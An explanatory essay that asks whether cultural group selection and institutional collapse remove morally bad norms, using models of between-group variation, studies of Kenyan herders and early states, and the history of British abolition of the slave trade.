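# Does history weed out bad moral norms? Cultural evolution and institutional collapse as a check on moral error

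## What does it mean to say that bad norms are weeded out?

Some moral rules that whole civilisations once took for granted, such as those that permitted slavery or called for human sacrifice, have almost no defenders today. One explanation is that societies with bad rules tend to fall apart, lose wars, lose members, or drop their own ways and copy a more successful rival. On this account, competition between societies makes bad rules rarer over the centuries, whether or not anyone recognises that they are bad.

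The account draws on work by biologists and anthropologists, who study how practices spread, and by moral philosophers, who ask whether a practice's spread has anything to do with whether it is right. These two questions are easy to confuse, so the terms need some care.

### Norms, institutions and cultural evolution

A social norm is a shared rule of conduct that people follow partly because others follow it and expect them to. In many countries, people used to smoke in restaurants without asking permission; most smokers now would not, and would expect hostile looks if they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses smoking as an example of a norm that changed quickly. It contrasts norms with habits that people merely happen to share, such as brushing their teeth in the morning, which they would keep doing even if they learned that their neighbours had stopped.

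In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think people should. A norm can therefore persist even after everyone has privately come to dislike it, because each person still believes that the others approve.

An institution is a lasting set of norms and roles, with means of enforcement. A school, for example, has teachers, pupils and a head, each with tasks that make little sense without the others, and it carries on after every pupil and eventually every teacher has left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, by Seumas Miller, treats norms as parts of institutions and points out that rules such as driving on the left and eating with chopsticks do not together make an institution. Disapproval can serve as enforcement in place of police and prisons, as in Miller's example of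 a long-standing system of informal exchange between societies that have no laws in common. Slavery, monogamous marriage and the courts are all institutions in this sense. They are usually harder to change than a single norm, since some people depend on them for their living or their rank.

Cultural evolution is change over time in what people learn from one another, as some beliefs and practices spread and others die out. For example, a home cook picks up dozens of recipes over the years, finds many too fussy or too bland to repeat, and makes a few again and again. Those few are the ones the cook's children and friends are likely to learn. In *Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi (2024) counts anything that people learn socially as culture, from skills and languages to norms and institutional rules. He notes that culture differs greatly from genetic inheritance because people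 get their genes only from their parents, but they also learn from teachers, friends, books and the internet.

The word "evolution" does not imply improvement. According to Mesoudi, social scientists of the early twentieth century turned away from evolutionary theories partly because they misread evolution as inevitable progress through fixed stages. Anyone who thinks cultural evolution makes norms *better* has to argue for that separately.

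### What selection requires

Selection is one kind of evolutionary change, and it requires differences, transmission and unequal success. The cook's recipes differ from one another, the cook passes some of them on, and some get made far more often than others. If any of these conditions is missing, selection stops. A cook with one recipe has nothing to choose between. If nobody learns the recipes, the good ones are lost when the cook dies, and if every dish is equally popular, the mix changes only by accident. Nobody has to plan the result, and genes play no part in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) explains, Darwin's scheme requires that offspring resemble their parents but does not specify what causes the resemblance, so learning can be the cause.

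The same three conditions can hold for whole societies. Societies have different norms. Children and newcomers learn the local ones, so a society's norms can last much longer than any of its members. Societies also differ in competitive success, meaning their ability to survive, grow, win conflicts and be imitated, regardless of their moral quality. When norms spread because the groups that hold them grow, win conflicts, attract migrants or are imitated, this is selection among societies, which researchers call cultural group selection.

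Much moral change happens without competition between societies. Legislatures banned smoking in restaurants after doctors showed that tobacco is harmful. Likewise, if slavery ended in some country only because campaigners there persuaded their fellow citizens, competition between societies did not remove it. So a list of bad norms that have disappeared is weak evidence for the weeding-out argument until somebody shows how each one disappeared.

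Some critics reject describing culture in evolutionary terms at all. Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin argued in 1999 that culture has no real counterpart to reproduction or natural selection, and that treating it as if it did leaves out the power relations and particular histories that explain why customs change. Defenders answer that evolutionary claims about culture vary in strength. The strongest is that ideas copy themselves much as genes do, which few researchers now believe. A more modest claim is that some practices become more common because they suit local demands better than their rivals. The weeding-out argument requires the second claim but not the first.

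### The argument, premise by premise

Stated in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Societies differ in their norms, and pass those norms on.
2. Morally worse norms reduce a society's competitive success.
3. Norms that lose disappear, and better ones replace them.
4. This happens soon enough to matter.

If all four premises hold, history corrects moral errors, or at least the serious ones, even where nobody recognises them as errors. The premises describe tendencies, so one cruel empire that lasts for centuries does not refute them, just as one heavy smoker who lives to ninety does not refute the link between tobacco and cancer.

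Few people dispute the first premise, although the size of the differences matters. The argument depends mostly on the second, which links being wrong to losing. That link is somewhat plausible, since a society that terrorises part of its population might waste talent and spend heavily on guards.

The third premise does not follow from the second, although it may seem to, because a norm can badly harm a society and still persist. Bicchieri's example is corruption, which can bring a country to the brink of collapse without producing any overhaul of the system. Her account of norms helps explain this, since an official who expects every colleague to take bribes gains little by being the first to refuse. The defeat of a bad norm also does not guarantee a better successor, since the conquerors of a slaveholding kingdom may keep slaves themselves.

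"Soon enough", in the fourth premise, can mean soon enough to help the people a practice harms, or fast enough to keep up with new errors. A practice that takes a thousand years to die out has harmed some forty generations by then, and the correction comes too late for most of them. And if new errors arise faster than selection removes old ones, the total never falls, even if each error is eventually removed.

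The idea is at least as old as evolutionary theory. In *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), Charles Darwin tried to explain how self-sacrifice could have evolved. Within a tribe, the bravest men tend to die young and leave fewer children than the selfish, so natural selection among individuals should work against courage. Darwin thought the social virtues could still spread inside a tribe through the hope of receiving help in return and, even more, through the love of praise and the dread of blame. Competition between tribes would then spread them further. A tribe with many members who were "always ready to aid one another" would, he wrote, "be victorious over most other tribes". It would eventually lose to a tribe with even more of these virtues, and in this way the standard of morality would rise everywhere.

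Darwin's argument contains early forms of the first three premises. He said little about the fourth, except that the advance would be slow. He was also more cautious than the famous passage suggests. He found it very difficult to say why one tribe had succeeded and another had not, and he agreed with the writer Walter Bagehot that history refutes the common view that progress is normal in human society. Darwin also did not clearly separate dispositions that children inherit from customs that they learn, whereas the modern version of the argument relies only on learned customs.

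Darwin lists the virtues of patriotism, fidelity, obedience, courage and sympathy. Most of these would be as useful to an army in an unjust war as in a just one, and nothing on the list concerns how the victorious tribe should treat the people it has beaten. Whether the spread of these virtues amounts to moral progress depends on what "better" means, and we cannot settle that from Darwin's account of who wins.

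### A standard other than survival

If we define a bad norm as one that causes its society to lose, the second premise means only that norms which cause societies to lose cause societies to lose. This is true by definition, but it gives no reason to expect that slavery will end or that cruelty will become rarer. Slavery would even count as good if slaveholders had conquered the world. To make a claim about morality, the argument needs a definition of "bad" that could also apply to a winning norm.

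In his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's friend and public defender, blamed the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest". "Fittest" suggests "best", which has moral connotations, so people expect moral improvement from a process that only sorts living things by how well they suit their conditions. The warning applies to societies as much as to animals and plants.

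A moral error is a norm or moral conclusion that is wrong by some standard other than its own success. The standard could be an objective moral truth, if there is one, or something more modest, such as what people would still approve of after long and well-informed reflection. The argument works with either. It does not apply under strict relativism, which holds that each society's norms are right for that society, because then there are no errors to weed out.

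No theory of ethics is generally accepted, but there is close to general agreement that some practices are wrong, including slavery, human sacrifice, genocide, the routine torture of prisoners, and the killing of wives and daughters in the name of honour. These practices can serve as test cases. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) discusses most of them, along with several that are still disputed, such as abortion, the slaughter of animals for food and mass imprisonment. The disputed practices make poor tests, because an argument over whether selection was removing them would turn into an argument over whether they were wrong.

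Counting only the moral errors that people agree on is likely to overstate how well history weeds out bad norms. People agree that these practices were wrong partly because the practices lost, and an error that had won everywhere would not be counted.

### Errors that nobody notices

Williams argues that people cannot reliably see their own moral mistakes. If they could, they would have little need of selection to correct them. Crusaders, inquisitors and colonisers were often proud of what they did, and he finds it hard to believe that so many people were pretending. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they went on owning slaves and crucifying people. Williams sees no reason to think that the present generation is the first to have no such blind spots.

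Williams also imagines a society that accepts fifteen practices, and someone who is 95 per cent confident of each that it is not a moral catastrophe. If the fifteen judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent, so it is more likely than not that at least one of the practices is catastrophically wrong. The exact figure should not be given much weight, because the 5 per cent doubt is an assumption and the judgements may well not be independent. Somebody with a sound moral outlook will tend to get many of them right at once, which would raise the chance that all are right. Williams thinks the figure is too optimistic, because the real list of possible errors is much longer than fifteen. Even if the chance of error is lower than this calculation suggests, a society that feels sure of each of its practices has some reason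 to want a check from outside its own opinions.

Advice from AI systems makes such a check more urgent. Engineers can learn from a bridge that falls down, but a moral mistake may produce no visible failure. In *No easy eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even with material abundance and no obvious catastrophe, the future could fall far short of what humanity might have achieved. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They were describing AI safety research, but moral questions fit the description at least as well. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, warns that AI could turn out to be especially bad at philosophy, in part because training needs either huge amounts of data or fast, cheap feedback, and philosophy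 provides neither. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* wrote that bad scientific ideas can die, while bad philosophical ones live for ever. People may come to accept moral conclusions mainly because AI systems recommend them, and stop working through the reasons themselves. If few people are looking for mistakes and no experiment can expose them, the only check left could be what happens to the societies that act on them.

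There are two objections to relying on that check. First, competition rewards survival and power, and a norm can promote both without being morally right. Second, even if selection favours better norms in the long run, it may be far too slow to correct a moral conclusion that people have adopted on the advice of AI systems.

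## How does competition between societies change their norms?

History can weed out a norm only if a society's failure makes its norms rarer. Failure does not always have this effect, because a defeated people can keep its customs and the victor can adopt them. In the 1980s the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson began to work out when competition between groups changes what people believe and do. They wanted to explain why human beings, unlike other vertebrates, cooperate with huge numbers of strangers. The weeding-out argument relies on the mechanism they described, although they were not writing about moral progress.

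### Replacement, imitation and migration

Norms spread most literally when one group replaces another. Groups whose norms help them grow, settle internal quarrels or win wars take over the land, and often the members, of other groups. In what is now South Sudan, the Nuer were better organised for war than the neighbouring Dinka and expanded at their expense. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, notes that the Nuer killed some Dinka but absorbed many more. Similarly, the Comanche's captives and their descendants became Comanche within a generation or two. A losing group's norms can therefore disappear even when many of its people survive.

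One group can replace another without war. The sociologist Michael Hout and colleagues found that birth rates mattered more than conversions in explaining why some Protestant churches in the United States grew in the twentieth century while others shrank.

A group can also copy a more successful one. The first makers of synthetic dyes were British, but German firms persuaded their provincial governments to support research chemists at the universities, hired the chemists' students, and set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 the German firms dominated the world market. British and American governments, universities and firms copied the German arrangement on a large scale only after they had seen what organised research could do in the Second World War.

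Finally, people can move from one society to another. Many migrants today leave countries with a weak rule of law for countries where it is stronger. In a laboratory experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, people readily left model societies in which nobody could punish free-riders and joined ones in which members could. Each departure weakens the society left behind and may push its leaders to adopt foreign norms to keep more people from leaving.

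How much moral improvement to expect depends on which of these processes causes most of the change in norms. War spreads norms that help societies win wars, like most of the virtues on Darwin's list. Imitation spreads whatever people believe made their neighbours rich or strong. Imitators can copy the wrong norm, or adopt the words without the practice. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons, a norm they probably borrowed from higher-status neighbours, but Smith reports that parents invest more in their daughters.

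Migration looks more promising, since people who choose where to live have good reason to avoid places that would treat them badly. But it reflects only the preferences of people who can leave. Enslaved people usually cannot, and free migrants may even be attracted to a slaveholding society by the wealth its slaves produce.

### Why contact does not make all societies alike

Selection between groups needs differences between them, and differences in norms can survive migration better than genetic ones. Migrants pass their genes on to their children, so even a little migration makes neighbouring populations nearly identical genetically. But migrants can drop their old norms, and their children usually learn the norms of the place where they grow up.

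Several pressures push newcomers towards the local norm. People often copy what most of those around them do. Many norms also benefit people only when others share them. For example, a merchant who keeps using the old weights and measures after the rest of the town has switched will soon lose customers. Groups may punish those who deviate. Learners also use accent, dress and religion to tell who belongs to the group, and they tend to copy members rather than outsiders.

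*How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* examines the border between French-speaking and German-speaking Switzerland, where the two populations are almost genetically identical. Their cultural differences have remained stable despite continuing contact, and extend to choices about health and having children, where one might expect biology to limit the influence of custom.

Complicated institutions are especially hard to copy. A visitor seldom sees a whole court system at work, and even its judges may be unable to explain every unwritten rule it depends on. One villager also can't try out a court alone, because it is useless until enough people accept its rulings.

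These obstacles preserve the differences that selection requires, but they also slow selection down. If outsiders cannot easily copy a better institution, it may not spread until conquest or migration carries it, and worse institutions survive in the meantime. Selection also reduces the differences it depends on, and once every society has the same norm, competition between societies can no longer remove it, however bad it is.

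### When can a costly norm spread?

Some norms, like courage in Darwin's tribes, help the group but disadvantage each person who follows them. Suppose a village expects every household to spend several days a year maintaining a shared canal. A household that stays at home gets the same water and keeps its time. If people copy those who do well, shirking spreads within the village. But villages with many contributors do better than villages with few. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the villages differ from one another.

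Researchers usually measure between-group variation with F_ST, the share of a trait's total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. Nautilus' *The Cultural Distances Between Us* explains it with eye colour. F_ST is 1 if everyone in one population has blue eyes and everyone in another has brown eyes, and 0 if both populations have the same mix of colours. To apply the measure to culture, researchers treat each survey question as they would a location in the genome.

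Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, set out the standard model of a costly norm. Each contributor gives up an amount c, and every member of the group, contributor or not, receives b multiplied by the share of members who contribute. A group of all contributors is therefore better off, by b − c per person, than a group with none, but within any group a contributor always does worse than a shirker by c.

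The advantage of contributing groups acts on the variation between groups, which is a fraction F_ST of the total. The disadvantage of contributing individuals acts on the variation within groups, which is the remaining 1 − F_ST. So the norm spreads if

(b − c) × F_ST > c × (1 − F_ST)

or, rearranged,

(b − c) / c > (1 − F_ST) / F_ST.

The left side is the group's gain divided by the individual's loss. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath used this form of the condition in 2009. As Khan explains in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, their version compares how much a group's average success rises as contributors become more common with how much an individual loses by being one. The group's gain is the benefit minus the cost of contributing. Beheim and Bell's supplementary materials also give the condition in terms of the full benefit, b, without subtracting the cost,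 c, which simplifies it to F_ST > c/b.

Suppose two villages are the same size, and 55 per cent of households maintain the canal in one and 45 per cent in the other. F_ST is then 0.01, and the norm can spread only if the group's gain is more than 99 times the individual's loss. Few customs are likely to be that productive. If the shares are about 66 and 34 per cent, F_ST is 0.1 and the gain need only exceed 9 times the loss. At 90 and 10 per cent, F_ST is 0.64, and the norm can spread even if the gain is little more than half the loss.

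The condition does not refer to anyone outside the group. A norm that young men should risk their lives stealing a neighbouring group's cattle can satisfy it as easily as a norm about canals, if the raids bring in enough cattle.

It also assumes, often wrongly, that following the norm leaves the individual worse off by the same amount whatever everyone else does. Beheim and Bell discuss Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who work together can catch a stag, but anyone who waits for a stag alone goes hungry and would do better to chase a hare. Once enough people hunt stags, each of them does better by hunting stags too, and the practice spreads even if F_ST is zero. Until then, it can spread only if stag hunters are concentrated in certain groups.

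In other situations, large cultural differences between groups can slow the spread of a beneficial practice. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia need a harpooner, a helmsman and someone to bail out the boat, as well as carpenters and a blacksmith on shore. Skills like these are most valuable where they are rare, but a high F_ST means that people with the same skill are concentrated in the same groups. Beheim and Bell find that the slowing can occur in such cases, and also in some cases where people simply need to agree on a shared rule. A high F_ST therefore favours better norms only in certain kinds of social interaction, even if "better" just means better for the group.

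### How different are neighbouring societies?

Bell, Richerson and McElreath used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs, to measure cultural differences between neighbouring nations, and compared these with genetic differences. The typical cultural F_ST was more than ten times the genetic one. Khan calculated the required ratio of gain to loss from their medians as about 14 for culture and about 312 for genes. This difference between culture and genes is the main reason many researchers who reject group selection on genes take it seriously for culture.

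Most later measurements support the same conclusion. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) measured F_ST among herders in northern Kenya and collected values from other research. The table gives some of these values and the ratio of group gain to individual loss that each implies.

| Groups compared | F_ST | Gain must exceed cost by a factor of | Source |
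|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring countries, culture (median) | about 0.07 | 14 | Khan |
| Neighbouring countries, genes (median) | about 0.003 | 312 | Khan |
| The United States or China and other countries, culture | 0.10 to 0.20 | 9 to 4 | Handley and Mathew |
| Kenyan ethnic groups, culture | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10 to 4 | Handley and Mathew |
| Kenyan clans and territorial sections, culture | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 | Handley and Mathew |

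Culture and genes differ greatly in how much of their variation lies between groups, but the figures for culture also vary widely. Among these Kenyan herders, a costly norm has a fair chance of spreading if it benefits the whole ethnic group, but a much smaller chance if it benefits only one clan. Other surveys give lower figures. Economists who compared ethnic groups living in the same country found that only about 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in cultural norms lay between the groups. At that level, a costly norm would need to bring a gain of roughly 50 to 100 times its cost to spread.

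All these figures come from people living today. Most ethnographers of smaller societies recorded the norm but seldom counted how many people followed it, so F_ST is unknown for nearly all the societies whose rivalry might have removed bad norms in the past. A high F_ST shows only that there is variation between groups for selection to act on. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework to the adoption of sustainable management practices in California viticulture* calculates F_ST for 44 vineyard practices in three regions, and treats the result as a first step towards finding out whether selection is happening.

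### Evidence from herders and from early states

Handley and Mathew also tested a prediction of the theory. If competition between culturally different groups has shaped norms of cooperation, people should be most willing to cooperate with strangers whose norms resemble their own. The four peoples in the study, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, compete for pasture, water and livestock. They sometimes agree to share and sometimes raid one another. Successful raiders take the animals and may drive the losers off the best grazing land.

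Handley and Mathew asked people from nine clans about 49 norms of pastoral life and used the answers of 759 of them to calculate how much the norms of each pair of groups differed (F_ST). They also told 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, and varied the stranger's group. People were less likely to say the stranger deserved cooperation the more the norms of the stranger's group differed from those of their own. An increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 almost halved the predicted probability that they would say so. When Handley and Mathew analyzed each kind of norm separately, differences over raiding predicted cooperation best.

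Groups with more different norms also tended to live farther apart (the correlation was 0.93), so the effects of culture and geography are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew found no significant effect of geography once they had allowed for culture, and they note that raiding norms, the best predictor, follow distance less closely than other norms do. The Rendille, who are few and militarily weak, were an exception to the pattern, because they were more willing to cooperate with the stronger Samburu than with another Rendille clan. Handley and Mathew suspect that Rendille elders deliberately chose friendship with the Samburu, in which case selection among groups did not produce the norm.

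The study fits the theory well, but it records attitudes at one moment and does not show that any norm spread because the groups that held it won. For more direct support, Handley and Mathew cite earlier research on businesses, which found that stronger competition between firms made people within them cooperate more.

If selection among groups did shape the herders' norms, it made people generous and peaceable mainly towards their own group. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found that raids between ethnic groups caused about half of deaths among Turkana men, while violence among the Turkana themselves caused about 1 per cent. Turkana warriors disapproved of raiding another Turkana territory, even when their own territory would share the spoils, but thought well of men who raided a different people. This is a mixed result for anyone who hopes that competition improves morals, because selection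 among groups could explain both why hundreds of thousands of unrelated people live in relative peace with one another and why they admire attacks on neighbouring peoples.

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, makes the case on a larger scale. Bureaucracies, standing armies and state religions are expensive, but he thinks societies keep them because societies that lack them lose to those that have them. In 2022 he and his colleagues tested rival explanations for the growth of large states using Seshat, a databank of past societies that covers thousands of years. They compared 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. The best fit combined rising agricultural productivity with new military technology, above all cavalry and iron weapons. Turchin's 2025 book *The Great Holocene Transformation* develops the argument at length.

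This is good evidence that war helped make societies larger and more elaborately organised, but much weaker evidence that it made them morally better. Turchin's team set out to explain the size and complexity of societies, and an empire can be large and complex while enslaving the people it conquers, as Rome did. A large state may well keep the peace among millions of subjects who would otherwise have fought one another, which is a moral gain. But if competition maintains costly institutions, then, as Smith points out, a long period without it should make them simpler and cheaper, which might mean smaller armies or neglected courts and canals.

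### Is it selection among groups at all?

Hardly any critics deny that some societies have displaced others because of their culture. Smith considers this irrefutable, and mentions the replacement of hunter-gatherers by farmers and the colonisation of the Americas. That colonisation is one of the clearest cases of cultural group selection and also one of the worst things one group of societies has done to another, which should worry anyone who expects selection to favour better norms.

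Smith's doubts are about the details of the theory. Early versions relied on people copying the majority even when it was bad for them. In the experiments Smith reviews, people often copied whoever earned the most instead. The top earners in cooperation games tend to be the most selfish, so this frequently reduced cooperation. Newer versions rely on people punishing norm-breakers simply for breaking a norm, but in the experiments people mostly punished when it was likely to benefit them later. If neither mechanism is strong, groups may not hold on to their norms as firmly as the theory requires.

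Smith also asks whether imitation and migration count as group selection. When a family chooses to move to a better-run country, presumably in the hope of a better life, nobody dies and no group reproduces. Smith answers that it depends on what one counts. If one counts the followers of each norm, it is reasonable to call this selection, because the better-run country's norms have gained followers. If one counts survival and children, as biologists usually do, no selection has occurred. Similarly, when a firm goes bankrupt, its practices may disappear, but its employees find other jobs and have no fewer children.

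A bad norm becomes rarer whether its followers die, leave or change their minds, so what we call this process matters much less to the weeding-out argument than what drives it. Conquest depends on which side is stronger, while imitation and migration depend on what people judge to be better, and so on how well they judge and what they care about.

Other critics argue that competition selects individual practices rather than whole cultures, which they see as loose collections of practices that societies adopt and drop separately. British and American firms, for example, could adopt the German research laboratory without adopting German law, religion or family life.

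If these critics are right, moral progress is somewhat easier, because a society can drop one bad practice without first losing a war, and can borrow a good one from a neighbour it otherwise despises. Conquest, by contrast, tends to spread the victor's norms together, so a cruel custom can spread along with an efficient tax system even if the custom did nothing to bring about the victory. But piecemeal copying also lets a successful society keep its worst practices, because neighbours may borrow its technology and courts while it faces no pressure to change the rest.

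### Norms that people choose

Smith's main alternative to selection among groups is that people often notice a norm is working badly and change it. In the 1970s fishermen in the Turkish village of Alanya were overfishing. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on rules for sharing out fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheats easy to catch. They did this without conquering anybody or copying a more successful village. Users of shared groundwater in parts of California also worked out their own rules for pumping, which surrounding districts then borrowed. Smith allows that the borrowing, though not the invention, could count as cultural group selection.

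The anthropologist Manvir Singh calls this kind of process subjective selection. People invent or come across practices, judge how well those practices serve their goals, and keep the ones that seem to work. This can be much quicker than conquest. Smith cites research on foragers whose habits of cooperation changed within a single generation, while norms probably take centuries to spread by conflict between groups.

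Subjective selection might also explain why norms around the world are less varied than Boyd and Richerson's theory suggests. If groups can settle on almost any rule and maintain it through punishment, some should have settled on very strange ones. Yet a survey of 60 cultures, which Smith cites, found that people everywhere approve of much the same things, such as helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. This may be because people choose rules that suit them. Smith concedes that the similarity could also have arisen because groups with destructive norms have already lost out to their rivals.

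The two accounts are compatible. Villagers can design a rule for their own reasons, and the village can then outgrow its neighbours because of it. Researchers cannot easily distinguish the accounts using surveys taken at one time, since both predict that most surviving norms will be fairly good for the groups that hold them. They have to follow particular norms through time to find out which process was responsible, and Smith describes such evidence as fragmentary.

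However, the two theories lead to different expectations about moral improvement. Under Boyd and Richerson's theory, a group can be stuck with a bad norm indefinitely unless competition from outside removes it. Under subjective selection, people can correct a norm themselves, without waiting for their society to fail, but only if they can see that something is wrong. The fishermen of Alanya could count their catch, but people are much worse at judging practices whose effects are slow or hard to trace. For example, a ceremony to bring rain will often seem to work, because it usually rains eventually.

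Even when people judge correctly, they are usually judging what is good for themselves. In Alanya, the people who made the rules would also suffer from bad ones. But a slaveholder who concludes that slavery serves his interests may be right, and where slaveholders write the laws, the slaves' opinion of slavery hardly counts. Subjective selection gives the people in charge no reason to abandon a rule that harms only others, so they are likely to keep it unless it begins to weaken them too.

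## Why might unjust norms make a society weaker?

People who profit from an unjust rule can still lose by it if those it harms work badly, run away, rebel or refuse to fight. Several philosophers think such losses are common enough to push norms in a moral direction over time. If they are right, societies with unjust norms are more likely to lose, as the second premise of the weeding-out argument requires.

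### Discontent as feedback

In *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1986) begins with a standard of rightness under which an arrangement is morally better the closer it comes to what people would rationally approve if they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. Survival is not part of this standard.

If a landowning class ignores its tenants' interests, the tenants will be worse off than they need to be, which creates a potential for unrest. At first this may show only as low morale or ignored orders, and it can happen while everyone, including the tenants, still believes the system is just. Years of discontent may lead the tenants to change their minds. If they press for better treatment and win concessions, the new rules will take more account of their interests. Railton compares this with the way individuals learn from frustration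 that they have been neglecting one of their own needs.

His examples include the rebellions against feudal estates and the later movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining. The protesters did not need a theory of justice. Long-suffering groups often act only when someone threatens their customary rights, and they help create a new order while demanding the old one back. Unrest has also won concessions without democracy, in societies that remained very hierarchical.

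Most of this happens inside a single society. It becomes selection among societies when discontent puts a society at a disadvantage against its rivals, for example because its tenants will not defend it against an invader. Railton gives the weeding-out argument only limited support here. He suggests that a society that neglects some of its members may produce less because it fails to develop their abilities, but may also produce more by getting more work out of them at lower cost. Which effect is larger depends on what the society produces and how.

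Discontent changes little unless the discontented have some power. They may be too scattered or too frightened to organise. They may have grown up believing that they deserve no better, and so may not even feel frustrated. Railton accepts this, and points out that plantation slavery in the Americas, one of the most brutal social arrangements ever, appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. He expects at most an uneven long-run trend towards including groups that can mobilise to some degree, and in some circumstances he expects the opposite.

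The same pressure can even lead a state to include one group while shutting out another. New York's constitution of 1821 dropped the property requirement for most white male voters but required black men to own property worth $250 to vote. White workingmen had become a political force, unlike the state's small black population.

Children and future generations cannot mobilise at all. Railton answers that other people come to treat their interests as their own, as parents do. This is surely true, but it depends on sympathy, and a powerless group puts no pressure on people who feel no sympathy for it. Under his standard of rightness, everyone's interests matter equally, but the pressure he describes is roughly proportional to a group's power. A government that could torture a small minority for decades without much trouble might fall within weeks if it stopped paying its soldiers.

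### Slavery as a test case

Slavery is a good test case because historians know a great deal about how it ended. Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, argues that slavery's injustice is part of the explanation for its disappearance. The philosopher Michael Blake (2012) summarises the reasoning in his review of Cohen's *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*. Slavery was unjust because it went against the slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity. The same facts made slavery harder to sustain, because they led slaves to resist, which caused their owners considerable losses, and led other people to oppose slavery on moral grounds.

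The weeding-out argument applies to slavery only if the slaves' resistance made slaveholding societies poorer or weaker than their rivals. If slavery ended mainly because outsiders opposed it on moral grounds, selection did not remove it, though Cohen's claim could still be true.

Blake doubts that knowing that an institution is unjust helps us much to predict how long it will last, because people are good at convincing themselves that an unjust arrangement is just. He gives the example of Americans on low incomes who vote against policies that would narrow the gap between them and the rich. Not everyone will agree that this gap is unjust, but his general point holds, since other excuses for injustice may succeed even though the slaveholders' excuses failed.

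Slave resistance was most successful in Haiti, then the French colony of Saint-Domingue. The slaves rose in 1791, and by 1804 they had defeated French, Spanish and British forces and founded an independent state without slavery. This is a nearly pure case of an institution destroyed by the people it wronged. But the revolution did not start a general decline of slavery. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) note that by 1805 sugar production had reached record levels for all the other major importers of slaves.

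Slavery was often very profitable. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated that slave farms in the American South were about 35 per cent more efficient than family farms in the North. Other economic historians heavily criticised the book, including that figure. But according to a review essay in *The New York Review of Books*, later research has confirmed the broader claim that slave labour could be productive and could be adapted to mines, factories and modern sugar mills.

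Sugar from Britain's Caribbean colonies seems to have been so profitable partly because the enslaved people who grew it could not refuse the plantations' harsh discipline. After Britain freed the slaves, free workers would not accept that discipline. The planters turned to indentured labourers from Asia and Africa, but even then could not restore the colonies' old competitive position. In this case injustice was a source of economic strength, contrary to the second premise.

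### Why Britain gave up the slave trade

In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery because its sugar colonies were in decline. If he had been right, abolition would have been a fairly good example of a bad institution failing and then disappearing.

Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) used British trade statistics, the kind of evidence Williams had relied on, to show that the colonies were not declining when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Their share of Britain's overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century, and their long decline began only after the ban cut off the supply of new slaves. Most historians now reject Williams's account of the decline, although it remains popular in the Caribbean. Martinez's *Slave Trade on Trial* also denies that industrial capitalism ended the slave trade, and gives much of the credit to treaties that international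 and national courts enforced.

Britain had a lot to lose from abolition. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Both shares were rising. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 the British share of the world's sugar had fallen to 15 per cent.

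Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. That is nearly eight times the share that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 British people also died, most of them from disease, and Britain's searches of foreign ships led to serious quarrels with France and the United States.

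The historian Alan Lester points out that only 0.05 per cent of national income a year went on suppressing the trade. The rest of the total consists of compensation to slaveholders, lost trade and customs revenue, and higher sugar prices. Estimates of lost trade depend on guesses about what would have happened without abolition, so they are less certain than records of spending. Lost trade still belongs in the total here, because competition depends on how a country does compared with its rivals, and Britain's rivals were taking the business it gave up.

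In 1833 Parliament agreed to pay £20 million in compensation, about 5 per cent of Britain's annual output, to the owners of more than 800,000 slaves, and nothing to the slaves. Nearly 1.5 million people had signed petitions for emancipation that year, and most of them had no obvious economic reason to sign.

Kaufmann and Pape argue that the anti-slavery campaigners mainly wanted to rid their own society of corruption, and succeeded partly because governments needed their political support. But moral conviction seems to have kept the policy going. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who examined parliamentary votes on whether to end the navy's anti-slavery patrols. They found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for the patrols, even though these occupied more than 14 per cent of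 the fleet at their peak.

Gwee and Tan also find that the patrols themselves reduced the trade only modestly. The major change came in 1850, when Brazil, the largest remaining market, passed a law against importing slaves. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, but their figure includes the trade ended by decisions Britain forced on Brazil and Cuba. The two accounts differ less than these findings suggest, since Gwee and Tan agree that the seizure of Brazilian ships helped bring about the 1850 law.

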